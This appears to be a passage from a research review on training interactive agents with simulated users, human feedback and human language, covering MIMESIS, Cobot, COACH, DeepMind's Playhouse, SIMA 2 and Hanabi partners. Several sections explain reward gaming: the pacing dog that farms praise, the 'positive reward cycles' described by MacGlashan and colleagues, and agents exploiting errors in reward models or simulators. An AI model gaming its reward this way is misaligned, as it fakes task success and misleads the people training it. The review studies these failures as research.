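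More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. More surprisingly, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0, even though it was built to simulate users and trained on the user side of WildChat. Suh and colleagues followed the same method for their fine-tuned simulator. Asking a chatbot for help with a story is very different from following detailed instructions to get an airline to change a booking, so human data from one setting may be a poor guide to behaviour in another.

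The index compares group averages, so a simulator that is always mildly impatient could match a population in which some people are very impatient and others not at all. The human participants were also playing customers in assigned situations, and someone who has really missed a flight may behave differently.

### A simulator built for training agents

Later work also supports learning from human conversations, though it combines this with other training methods. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulated user trained in three stages. A model with 9 billion parameters first learned to continue real conversations from the user's side. It then learned from a collection in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so that it would produce a private thought before speaking. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded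 it for performing well in a range of simulation tasks and for showing 13 behaviours found in real conversations, including judging answers by unstated criteria, gradually changing the requirements, and declining to answer a clarifying question.

The team first tested how different simulated users affected the difficulty of the agent's job. A fixed agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 per cent of τ-bench tasks with real people, but between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent when leading commercial models played the customer. With two small models that had no special training, it completed about 48 and 49 per cent. With every purpose-built simulator, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real people. An off-the-shelf model can therefore make the job too easy or too hard, so a more difficult simulator is not necessarily more realistic.

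Phan and colleagues then froze their simulator, MIMESIS, and trained an agent with it. They trained another agent by the same method, with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents across eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had encountered before. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54 on average, and the one trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.10. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine users, including GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5.

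A further gain came from the simulator's private thoughts. After a practice conversation, a coaching model read what the simulated user had thought and said next, and wrote a short note on how the agent could have replied better. The training program then calculated how likely the agent was to write each word of its original reply with the note and without it:

Δ = log π(word | conversation, note) − log π(word | conversation)

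Words that the note made more likely received more weight in the next update. Training this way raised the agent's average score to 31.09, and the finished agent works without notes. Simulated users have an advantage over most live ones here because they can explain their reaction to every reply, which people rarely do. However, a model generates these thoughts, and they may not match what a real user would think.

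Real people helped to show how difficult the simulated users were, but nobody tested the trained agents with people. The experiment also can't show which difference between MIMESIS and GPT-5.5 was responsible, because they differ in size, training data and much else. Suh and colleagues, by contrast, varied the simulator but kept its underlying model the same.

### Users who leave things out

Making overly forthcoming role-playing users less forthcoming is not enough, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in an October 2026 test reported in *Not Every User Says It All*. A language model played a customer who answered every question fully. Before the reply reached the agent, a program replaced randomly chosen sentences with the word "inaudible". The customer did not know what had been removed. This method left the customer's knowledge and goals unchanged, whereas asking the model to be vaguer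 might have changed them.

The agents handled shop requests in a newer version of τ-bench and made bookings in a test called ToolWOZ. The table shows the success rates of agents built on a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Agent trained with | Shop: full replies | Shop: 40% of sentences masked | Bookings: full replies | Bookings: 40% of sentences masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
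| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% of sentences masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Every agent did worse when sentences were missing from the user's replies. Agents trained on these masked replies handled them no better than agents trained on full replies, beyond the variation between training runs. Mixing different amounts of masking during training, or increasing it gradually, made no clear difference either. Warning the agent in its prompt about incomplete replies made it ask for missing information five times as often, but its success rate hardly changed.

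Asking could still help. The team returned to 150 points where the masking seemed to have removed a needed detail and tried different continuations. One request at the right moment recovered much more than a request after every masked sentence. The agent had trouble recognising which details it still needed, and it listed as missing about half of the details it had already received.

The training method probably contributed. In ordinary GRPO, every turn of a conversation receives the same advantage A_i. An agent that asks for a missing date and then makes an unrelated mistake is penalised for both. Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent write down, before each action, what the task required, what was missing and how it was trying to get it. The program used these notes to find turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation, and compared what happened next. In simplified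 form, turn t of conversation i received

A_{i,t} = A_i + (G_{i,t} − average G in that situation) / σ

where G is the final reward, discounted by how many turns were still needed to reach it. A well-timed question could now earn credit of its own.

With this method, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained with masked replies completed 76.8 per cent of bookings with masked customers, compared with 72.0 per cent for ordinary GRPO. With customers whose replies arrived in full, the figures were 84.1 and 78.7 per cent. The new method began with training on 33 of the model's own conversations, which the GRPO agent did not have, but this head start does not explain the result, because a rival method with the same start reached only 57.9 per cent. The new method also did better with masked customers on the shop tasks, though only slightly for the larger model. Changing the training method helped more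 than masking the simulated customers' replies, since an agent trained by the new method with full replies served masked customers at least as well as an agent trained by GRPO with masked ones.

No people took part in these tests, and masking is more like a bad telephone line than a person who withholds information. The agent can tell from the word "inaudible" that something is missing, whereas a person who leaves out a detail gives no such sign. People also don't omit things at random. For example, someone may avoid mentioning a budget until an assistant suggests something too expensive. The fine-tuned simulator and MIMESIS could both learn such patterns from human conversations, which may be why training with either of them helped while training with random gaps did not.

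### When the assistant outgrows its simulator

Even a simulator trained on good human data learns how people replied to the assistants in that data. Suh and colleagues, for example, trained on messages that WildChat users wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As a new assistant learns, its replies become unlike any in those conversations, and the simulator has to extrapolate how people would respond. If its errors raise the reward, training will push the assistant further toward the replies that cause them.

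Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice session partway through a real conversation and simulating only the next few messages, so that errors have less time to build up. But an early clarifying question may help only several turns later, and an assistant that practises in short stretches could fail to learn its value. Suh and colleagues also propose retraining the simulator from time to time on people's conversations with the improved assistant, much as Carroll and colleagues suggested for their Overcooked clones. This would require some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

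## Training with people: Cobot, adaptive teachers and the Playhouse

Researchers often train agents with simulated users and frozen clones because people's time is scarce. Some have nevertheless put a human in the training loop, so that a person's live actions or judgements change what the agent learns. In May 2000, a team at AT&T Labs let the users of an online community reward and punish a program called Cobot. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* what the program learned over the next five months.

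### A program with 254 teachers

The community, LambdaMOO, was a text-based world of connected rooms where people chatted and typed commands to act out gestures. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually had five to twenty users. It could already answer questions, and the team now let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, raise a topic in one of four ways, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. In a roll call, a local word game, someone announced a feeling, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who shared it joined in.

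Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and the program counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker feedback. It learned separate preferences for each user and combined the preferences of whoever was present when choosing how to act. This kept the most enthusiastic trainers from deciding everything. It also let each person's feedback take effect quickly, which the team wanted because they expected users to lose interest if their training seemed to change nothing.

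Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. For the great majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to random, either because they had given too little feedback or because they had no steady preferences.

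For User M, however, Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. For User S, who gave feedback 69 times, it chose social comments 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random choice. When User M entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls, and it shifted back when M left. A few users' preferences also depended on the situation. One seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when several had just taken place, and another trained Cobot alone in its virtual home and appeared to want different behaviour there.

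Cobot's average reward per action fell over the five months, which in most reinforcement learning would mean that training had failed. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. One is that users got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, so the preferences Cobot was learning kept changing. The other is that users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wished. Users M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned well, both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on. But fatigue would have produced the same decline, and the logs are not enough to tell whether they were tired or satisfied.

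### The same step, praised and punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, report an experiment whose results fatigue cannot explain. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

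In this experiment, the dog followed a script and ignored all feedback, while its human teachers chose their own feedback. Depending on the participant's group, the dog spent its first two rounds walking straight across the green tiles ("bad"), taking a detour around them ("alright") or taking the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the table shows how people rated its first step.

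| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

All three groups had trained for the same length of time, so the difference must come from what they had seen the dog do before. People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback and argue that it is a useful way to teach. A teacher can praise a rough attempt early on, stop praising it once it is routine, and later criticise it when the learner can do better. Tutors do something similar when they gradually reduce their help as a child improves.

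### Feedback as an advantage

Their learning method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the learner's current habits. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π. The value of the state under that policy is the average over the actions the learner might take, and the advantage is the difference:

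V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

After each action, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where f is the teacher's feedback and α sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇π(a | s) points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, so praise strengthens the action and criticism weakens it. Dividing by π(a | s) compensates for the fact that common actions get more updates than rare ones.

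The update in state s, averaged over the learner's possible actions, is proportional to Σ_a ∇π(a | s) · f(s, a), where f(s, a) is the teacher's feedback. If the feedback is Q(s, a) minus an amount v(s) that is the same for every action, v(s) drops out of the sum, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. This leaves the standard formula for improving long-run reward. The feedback is an advantage when v(s) equals V(s), so a teacher who compares each action with the learner's usual behaviour gives a signal that the method can use directly. In theory, the policy then converges on a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

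Suppose the dog has three routes, with long-run values of 0 for crossing the green tiles, 6 for the detour and 10 for the shortest permitted route. At each stage of training, it takes its favourite route 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

| Dog's favourite route | V | Advantage of green tiles | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tiles | 1.6 | −1.6 | +4.4 | +8.4 |
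| Detour | 5.8 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Shortest route | 8.6 | −8.6 | −2.6 | +1.4 |

The detour is always worth 6, but the feedback on it goes from clear praise to almost nothing and then to criticism. If the policy is a softmax, which turns a preference score for each action into a probability, one update in the first stage, with α = 0.1 and f = 4.4, raises the probability of the detour from 10 to about 18 per cent.

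A scripted teacher that always gave 0, 6 and 10 would also be right on average, since the argument above allows v(s) to be zero. But it would teach less efficiently. In the last stage, each +6 for the detour would make the detour more likely, even though the dog usually does better, and only the larger rewards for the shortest route would correct this over many attempts. The scripted teacher would also never stop praising good work, so a learner built around it would have no practice with a teacher who does, and could mistake the silence for a sign that the action had become worse.

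Treating praise as a reward to maximise can also teach a learner to keep earning praise without finishing the task. If a teacher gives the dog 1 point for each step closer to the goal and nothing for each step away, the dog can earn more by pacing between two tiles forever than by reaching the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human feedback produced such "positive reward cycles". COACH avoids them by treating each piece of feedback as a comment on recent behaviour, without adding up the praise that future steps might bring.

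The advantage model only partly fits the dog experiment. It predicts feedback of about zero for the step when the dog has always taken the detour, because the dog is doing nothing new, but the group that saw this dog gave the harshest feedback of the three. That group's average did not differ significantly from the "good" group's, so the order of the two may be due to chance. Both groups still punished the step, which suggests that people judge an action against the best route as well as against the learner's habits.

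### Two minutes with a robot

The team also trained a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, so the program applied each signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that.

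The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. The trainer taught one of them using a technique from animal training. After the robot had learned to follow a pink ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, then reinforced the whole sequence with a single reward of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

For comparison, the trainer taught the same behaviours with an older method, TAMER, which predicts the feedback a person would give for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several steps, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still,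 and the trainer rewarded it once. TAMER had learned to predict many rewards for staying still, so the single reward lowered its estimate of that action's value, and the robot drove forward. A person who praises less as a learner improves would trigger this error repeatedly.

The comparison had only one trainer, a co-author who knew how to use COACH well, so it doesn't show how well ordinary users would do. The theory also had a flaw. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn poor policies even when the feedback is an advantage value, and they proved that a modified version converges, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*.

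### A house with two players

COACH learned quickly partly because its robot had only five actions and hand-designed visual features. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group instead wanted agents that could follow almost any simple request, phrased in conversational language, in a furnished virtual home. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the group's first paper, calls this home the Playroom, and a larger version was later called the Playhouse.

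Two people played at a time. The setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around the room and typed their own instruction, which the solver carried out. The group recorded 610,608 of these exchanges, about two years of play, with 320,144 different messages from setters. The requests were varied in a way that a programmer would have struggled to write, and some were vague. One setter asked for "the object next to the magenta table", probably meaning a toy aeroplane, but the solver reasonably lifted a keyboard.

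The group would have preferred to train agents while they interacted with people, but judged this impractical. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about 1,000 attempts before seeing a success. At 55 seconds each, the average length of the human exchanges, this takes more than 15 hours. Until then, all the feedback is the same. A yes-or-no judgement of an agent that succeeds with probability p carries at most

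H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 0.011 bits when p is 0.001 and almost 0.98 bits when p is 0.59, so each judgement of a half-competent agent can be worth about 85 judgements of an untrained one. The group therefore started with imitation and left human judgements for later.

Behaviour cloning gave the agents their basic skills. Extra exercises, such as deciding whether an instruction matched what was in view, improved their grasp of language. The agents then practised in pairs, with a setter inventing instructions and a solver carrying them out. A second network learned to distinguish human solvers from artificial ones, and the solver earned more reward the more human this network rated its behaviour. Early on, the artificial setters produced many impossible requests, so in half of the practice games the program copied the room from a recorded game and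 replayed the human setter's movements and words.

People watched videos of the trained solvers responding to recorded setters and judged whether they had succeeded.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 20% |
| With extra exercises | 37% |
| With extra exercises and practice with artificial setters | 47% |
| With all of these and practice with recorded setters | 57% |

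Human solvers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. With live people as setters, the best agent succeeded in 59 per cent of exchanges, slightly more than with recordings. The group suggests that a live setter may have stepped out of the agent's way. A recording cannot do this, so testing with recorded partners can make an agent look a little worse than it is.

A follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), used a larger house, five-minute games and 2.94 years of human play. Its agent learned without the practice games and succeeded with cooperative people 75 per cent of the time. The world and tasks had changed, so the gain over the earlier 59 per cent is only a rough measure of progress.

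### Turning judgements into rewards

By 2022, the agents were good enough for human feedback to be informative. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how DeepMind's team collected it. People gave instructions to an agent trained by imitation. In some games, a second person watched, took control of the agent when it failed, and then handed control back. Other people later watched the recordings and marked each moment when the player following the instructions made progress or went wrong. If the task was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, for example, they marked picking up the duck as positive and wandering into another room as negative. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 games, including some between two people. At five minutes a game, that is more than 30,000 hours of play, not counting the raters' time.

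The marks allowed the team to compare two moments in the same game. Comparing whole games would have been harder, because no two had the same room, requests and conversation. A reward model learned a score U for the game up to each moment. If a rater had marked progress between times t and t′, training made

σ( U(x_{≤t′}) − U(x_{≤t}) )

as large as possible, where x_{≤t} is everything observed up to time t and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the mark was negative, training pushed the difference the other way. The agent's reward at each step was the change in score:

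r_t = U(x_{≤t+1}) − U(x_{≤t})

Over a game, these rewards add up to the final score minus the first one. If picking up the duck raises U by 1 and dropping it lowers U by 1, an agent that keeps picking it up and dropping it gains nothing. This guards against reward cycles like the pacing dog's, as long as the model lowers the score for a step backwards by as much as it raised it for the step forwards.

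No live person took part in the reinforcement learning itself. The agent practised with replayed setters, whose recorded behaviour was fixed. The raters' instructions said to reward a relevant question, such as whether the setter meant the white ball or the red one, but a replayed setter could not answer it. So the team also tried frozen copies of human setters, which could respond. Agents trained with these copies did as well in live tests as those trained with replayed setters, but worse on a set of difficult requests.

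In the final live test, people gave instructions for five minutes and judged the results. The agent succeeded 89 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the human solvers' rate, and did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone. People had supplied the requests and the standard of success. Replaying their requests was enough for practice because most of these tasks required little from the setter after the first message.

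The team also tried a loop that came closer to learning with people who respond to the agent. For one kind of task, building a tower, they collected 55,000 games with the imitation-trained agent. They used the marks to train a better agent, collected another 66,000 games with that one, and trained again. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than people did. Carroll's and Suh's teams both proposed this kind of repeated collection for their models of people. The two rounds took 121,000 games for a single kind of task, or about 10,000 hours if every game ran for the usual five minutes.

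### Scripted tests and human judges

The Playhouse team also wrote six scripted tasks, with instructions such as "Put X next to Y" and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. They trained one group of agents by reinforcement learning on these tasks, using the result of the program's check as the reward, and compared them with agents trained on human judgements. Both groups had first been trained by imitation.

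The agents trained on the scripted tasks did well on them but scored poorly when people judged their responses to 162 requests taken from real games, such as "Arrange 3 objects in ascending order" and "Bring me 2 water swimming objects". Agents trained on human judgements, however, roughly doubled their success rate on the scripted task of placing one object next to another, even though they had never received a reward from that task.

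Among the experiments that involved people in training, this one comes closest to directly comparing scripted and human sources of learning, and the scripted group did worse. But the groups differed in both reward and instructions. One had a scripted reward and six types of scripted instruction, while the other had a reward based on human judgements and a huge range of human instructions. These differences are hard to separate because a scripted reward can't check most human requests. The narrow range of instructions may have hurt performance as much as the scripted reward did.

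*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same team, measures how well different tests predict agents' success with live people. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the agents in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Test | Correlation with live human evaluation |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 |
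| Human judgements of the agent continuing recorded games | 0.81 |

Scripted tasks were useful for spotting weak agents but became unreliable as the agents improved. Someone also has to decide details such as how high an object must rise to count as lifted. And an agent can do well on an object-handling test without being able to speak.

In the third test, the program replayed a human game up to a certain point, let the agent take over, and sent the result to people to judge. This took less than a sixth as much human time as a live evaluation, which needed about 2,200 five-minute games, or more than 180 hours, for each agent. But the setter did nothing after the agent took over, so the test could not cover conversations or handing over an object.

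### People's roles pass to models

Since then, models have taken over some of the work of setters and judges. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a later DeepMind agent, built on the Gemini model, that follows instructions in commercial video games as well as in the Playhouse. Most of its training data still came from recordings of people, including games with a human setter and solver. People also suggested most of the tasks for its reinforcement learning, and in some of the tests five raters judged each video.

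When the agent later taught itself to play ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, Gemini filled both human roles. One copy proposed tasks that suited the agent's current abilities and focused on its weaker skills. Another scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for success. The agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually succeeded at all of them. Its average score also overtook that of experienced human players.

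Gemini's scores were used both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so they could overstate the improvement. But the agent also got much further in the game when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour. Human judgement indirectly influenced the scores, because the SIMA team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings.

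Work on conversation has moved in a similar direction. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with a language model as the user because training needed so many replies. Five computer science doctoral students then tried the agents, which tended to do better with them than with the simulated user. Five people from one field are too few to show how other users would get on. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) instead trained models on real people's conversations and the comments they made in them. The collection of conversations was fixed, so nobody reacted to the improved model during training. As future work, the paper proposes a continuous loop in which a deployed model keeps learning from its users.

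Live teaching continues on a smaller scale. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) studied how 26 people changed the way they taught a robot by demonstration when the robot guided them. In these 2025 examples, people mainly provide demonstrations, check the judges and test the result, while models or recordings supply most of the repeated practice.

### The limits of human teachers

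Cost is one reason for this change, and scarce feedback is another. Most of Cobot's users gave little feedback, and *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) notes that real users of task assistants are often reluctant to give any. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback, which is safe, but learning stops if the teacher gets tired and stops responding.

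People also disagree with one another. In the 2020 Playroom study, individual raters matched the majority verdict on human solvers about 88 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness and some from ambiguity, such as how close counts as "near". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that eight people, unlike simulated raters, often gave different ratings to pieces of behaviour that had earned similar rewards from the environment. Some of this variation may be noise and some may reflect preferences that the programmed reward leaves out, but a sample of eight is too small to show how much of each there is.

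A single scale can also mix different complaints, since a low rating might mean that an action was ineffective or that it was rude. In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019) proposed giving human teammates a separate signal for unacceptable actions. The agent would choose the most effective action that its model of this signal allowed. The proposal assumes that everyone on a team shares the same norms, whereas Cobot needed separate preferences for each user.

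Human judges also adapt to the agent they are judging, which is valuable in a partner but makes their evaluations less consistent. The Playhouse team found that people gave somewhat easier requests to less capable agents, which inflates weak agents' success rates. A scripted test gives every agent the same requests.

A reward model trained on human judgements can make errors that an agent then learns to exploit. The judgements cover only the behaviour of earlier agents, so the model's scores become less reliable as a new agent departs from that behaviour. The tower experiment therefore needed fresh marks after each round. The Playhouse team also had to add artificial failures to the data, for instance by pairing a recording with the wrong instruction, to make the model's scores more accurate.

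Raters may also prefer actions that look good in the moment. If someone asks for a book at the bottom of a pile, the solver may have to put other objects on the floor first, and raters could mark each of those moves as a mistake. An agent trained on those marks might hesitate to move anything. The Playhouse team suggests collecting judgements of longer stretches of play, but each stretch would yield only one judgement, so the agent would have even less feedback to learn from.

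## Human language in training: instructions, descriptions and conventions

People can influence an agent's training through text they have written, without ever interacting with the agent. This takes much less human effort than live practice, because a sentence written once can be used in millions of training games. An agent can use human language as an instruction, as a description that shapes what it learns, or as a convention that it shares with its partners. An instruction usually defines the task, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) points out that text can also help an agent learn a task it could have solved without language.

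### Instructions: from templates to human phrasing

A program that generates an agent's instructions resembles a scripted peer because it uses fixed wording, such as "Put a mug on the tray". A person may instead type "Keep the cup in atub". The Playhouse agents learned from requests that people had made, but most earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning learned only from instructions generated from templates. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, tested whether such agents could follow instructions phrased by people.

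The agent moved around a simulated room containing a bed, a tray and three movable objects. A program chose an object and a destination, and the agent earned a point for putting the object there. Any other placement ended the episode with no reward, so an agent that placed objects at random would succeed one time in six. The instruction templates used only 19 different words.

To collect human instructions, the team showed people a red object and a white bed or tray. The participants had to ask someone to put the red object on the white one without mentioning the colours. Their answers contained 180 different words, many typing errors and some mistakes, such as calling a toy train a tractor.

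Some of the agents read their instructions through BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The team kept BERT's weights frozen so that it would not overfit to the templates. In some versions, they added typing errors to the training sentences by replacing 1 per cent of the letters with letters from neighbouring keys.

| How the agent processed language | Templates | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Human instructions |
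|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from templates alone | 98% | 10% | 42% |
| Learned from templates with typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT and an extra trainable layer | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT, the extra layer and typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |

BERT helped most with synonyms. An agent can't learn from templates that a cup is much like a mug, but BERT had learned this from human writing. With human instructions, BERT alone added only seven percentage points, while training with typing errors alone added 14. Spelling was evidently a large part of the difficulty, and the agent needed both BERT and training with typing errors to reach 70 per cent.

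Unlike in most of the SocialAI experiments, the script clearly contributed to the failure here, because only the wording changed while the room, the objects and the reward stayed the same. But the agent's limitations don't explain all of the fall from 98 to 42 per cent. Other people carried out the same kind of instructions successfully only 69 per cent of the time, partly because some were ambiguous, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when any of the objects could be a toy. That figure is rough, since it comes from five testers and twenty episodes. If it is about right, problems with the wording that also affected people account for roughly half of the fall.

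In an easier task, the agent had to find and lift one of two objects. With human phrasing, it succeeded 66 per cent of the time without BERT and 76 per cent with it. People succeeded 75 per cent of the time. In both tasks, people had written the instructions beforehand, so nobody watched the agents or rephrased requests they misunderstood.

### Descriptions: predicting what people would write

Descriptions can affect an agent even if it never has to obey them. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained agents to also predict how people would describe a pattern, and tested whether this made the agents approach a puzzle more as people do.

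The patterns were 4 × 4 grids of red and white squares, of which there are 65,536. To find out which ones people consider natural, the team first showed 272 people grids with one square covered and asked which colour would make the grid follow "a very simple rule". The next person received the completed grid with a different square covered. After many rounds, the grids had drifted towards patterns that people expect, and the team kept the 500 most frequent.

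They also needed comparison grids that had similar statistics but that people had not chosen. To make these, they trained a neural network to guess the covered squares in the human grids, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy, and then used it in place of people in the guessing game.

In the puzzle, the agent starts with one red square showing and has to find all the other red squares while uncovering as few white ones as possible. It trained on human grids for a million episodes with PPO and then solved new grids of both kinds. Although it had trained only on human grids, it did better on the network's grids, while people did better on the human ones. The agent had apparently learned statistical regularities rather than the shapes that people notice.

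The team then asked another group of people to describe each human grid in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. Every grid received between 9 and 12 descriptions, at a total cost of $1,844. A language model converted each description into a list of 768 numbers, ψ, in such a way that similar meanings have similar lists. While solving the puzzle, the agent also had to produce a prediction ψ̂ of this list, and training minimised

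L = L_PPO + c · (average squared difference between ψ̂ and ψ)

where L_PPO is the usual PPO loss and c sets the weight of the extra task. As controls, other agents had to predict either the grid itself or a template description that listed the row and column of every red square. The team trained 15 agents of each kind.

| What the agent had to predict | Performance on human grids compared with the network's grids |
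|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Worse (p < .0001) |
| The grid itself | No clear difference (p = .252) |
| Template descriptions | Worse (p = .0016) |
| Human descriptions | Better (p < .0001) |

Agents that predicted human descriptions performed best on human grids, but on the network's grids they did worse than agents with no extra task (p = .021). The descriptions had therefore given the agents something like people's strengths and weaknesses, rather than simply making them more skilful. The comparison with the plain agents is not entirely fair, because the team tuned the plain agents' training settings separately. But all the agents with an extra task shared the same settings, so the comparison between human and template descriptions is sound.

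This contrast seems to come from how people shorten a description. They wrote about lines, letters and shapes, such as a "U shape", and often left details out. The template gives the position of every red square, so the amount of information can't explain the contrast. Suppose that one grid has its top two rows red and another has its bottom two. Their coordinate lists have no squares in common, but a person would call them "top half red" and "bottom half red", which shows that they are the same kind of pattern. Representing halves would help an agent predict such phrases.

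Another experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that abstraction matters more than whether the words come from people. They used a system called DreamCoder to write small programs that draw the grids. In one version, DreamCoder could save a frequently used sequence of steps as a new command. Agents that had to predict representations from this version also did better on human grids (p < .0001), but the difference was not significant when DreamCoder could not save commands (p = .11). Grids that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save commands.

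Kumar and colleagues accept that templates might also work if their designer built in the right abstractions. But it is hard to know which ones to include, much as the programmer of a scripted peer has to think of every hidden variable beforehand. People supply these abstractions without being asked, which is presumably why *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes language as a "vast reservoir of human concepts".

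The puzzle has no partner, so the experiment shows that descriptions can make an agent's expectations more human, but it doesn't test whether people would find the agent easier to work with. Descriptions also become harder to collect in larger worlds, which have far more situations to describe. Kumar and colleagues suggest collecting some from people and training a model to write the rest.

### Hanabi and its conventions

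Partners need shared expectations most when they can barely communicate, as in the cooperative card game Hanabi. The deck has five colours with ten cards each: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour, from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards but can see only the other player's.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card restores one. The game ends if the team plays three cards that don't fit on any pile.

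Players can seldom tell what to do with a card from a hint's literal meaning alone. If someone points to a card and says "red", the partner still doesn't know whether to play it now or save it because it is the last red 3. Many experienced players therefore agree that a colour hint means "play this" and a number hint means "save this". The opposite agreement works just as well, but if each player follows a different one, the pair will soon play the wrong cards.

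A learned agent can follow a convention that its partner was never told about. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two agents, without knowing which was which. One agent, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules. The other, Other-Play, learned through a form of self-play designed to discourage arbitrary conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more.

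Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. Experienced players were more critical of Other-Play than novices were, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another, after giving Other-Play several hints, complained that "he just throws it away".

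Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. They also note that some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, which nobody would guess. SmartBot was a scripted peer, and its script probably helped because it came from human ideas about how to play. The result shows that a team's score doesn't always reflect what people think of their partner, but a single agent of each kind is too few to show that people prefer scripts in general.

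### Telling the agent and the person the same thing

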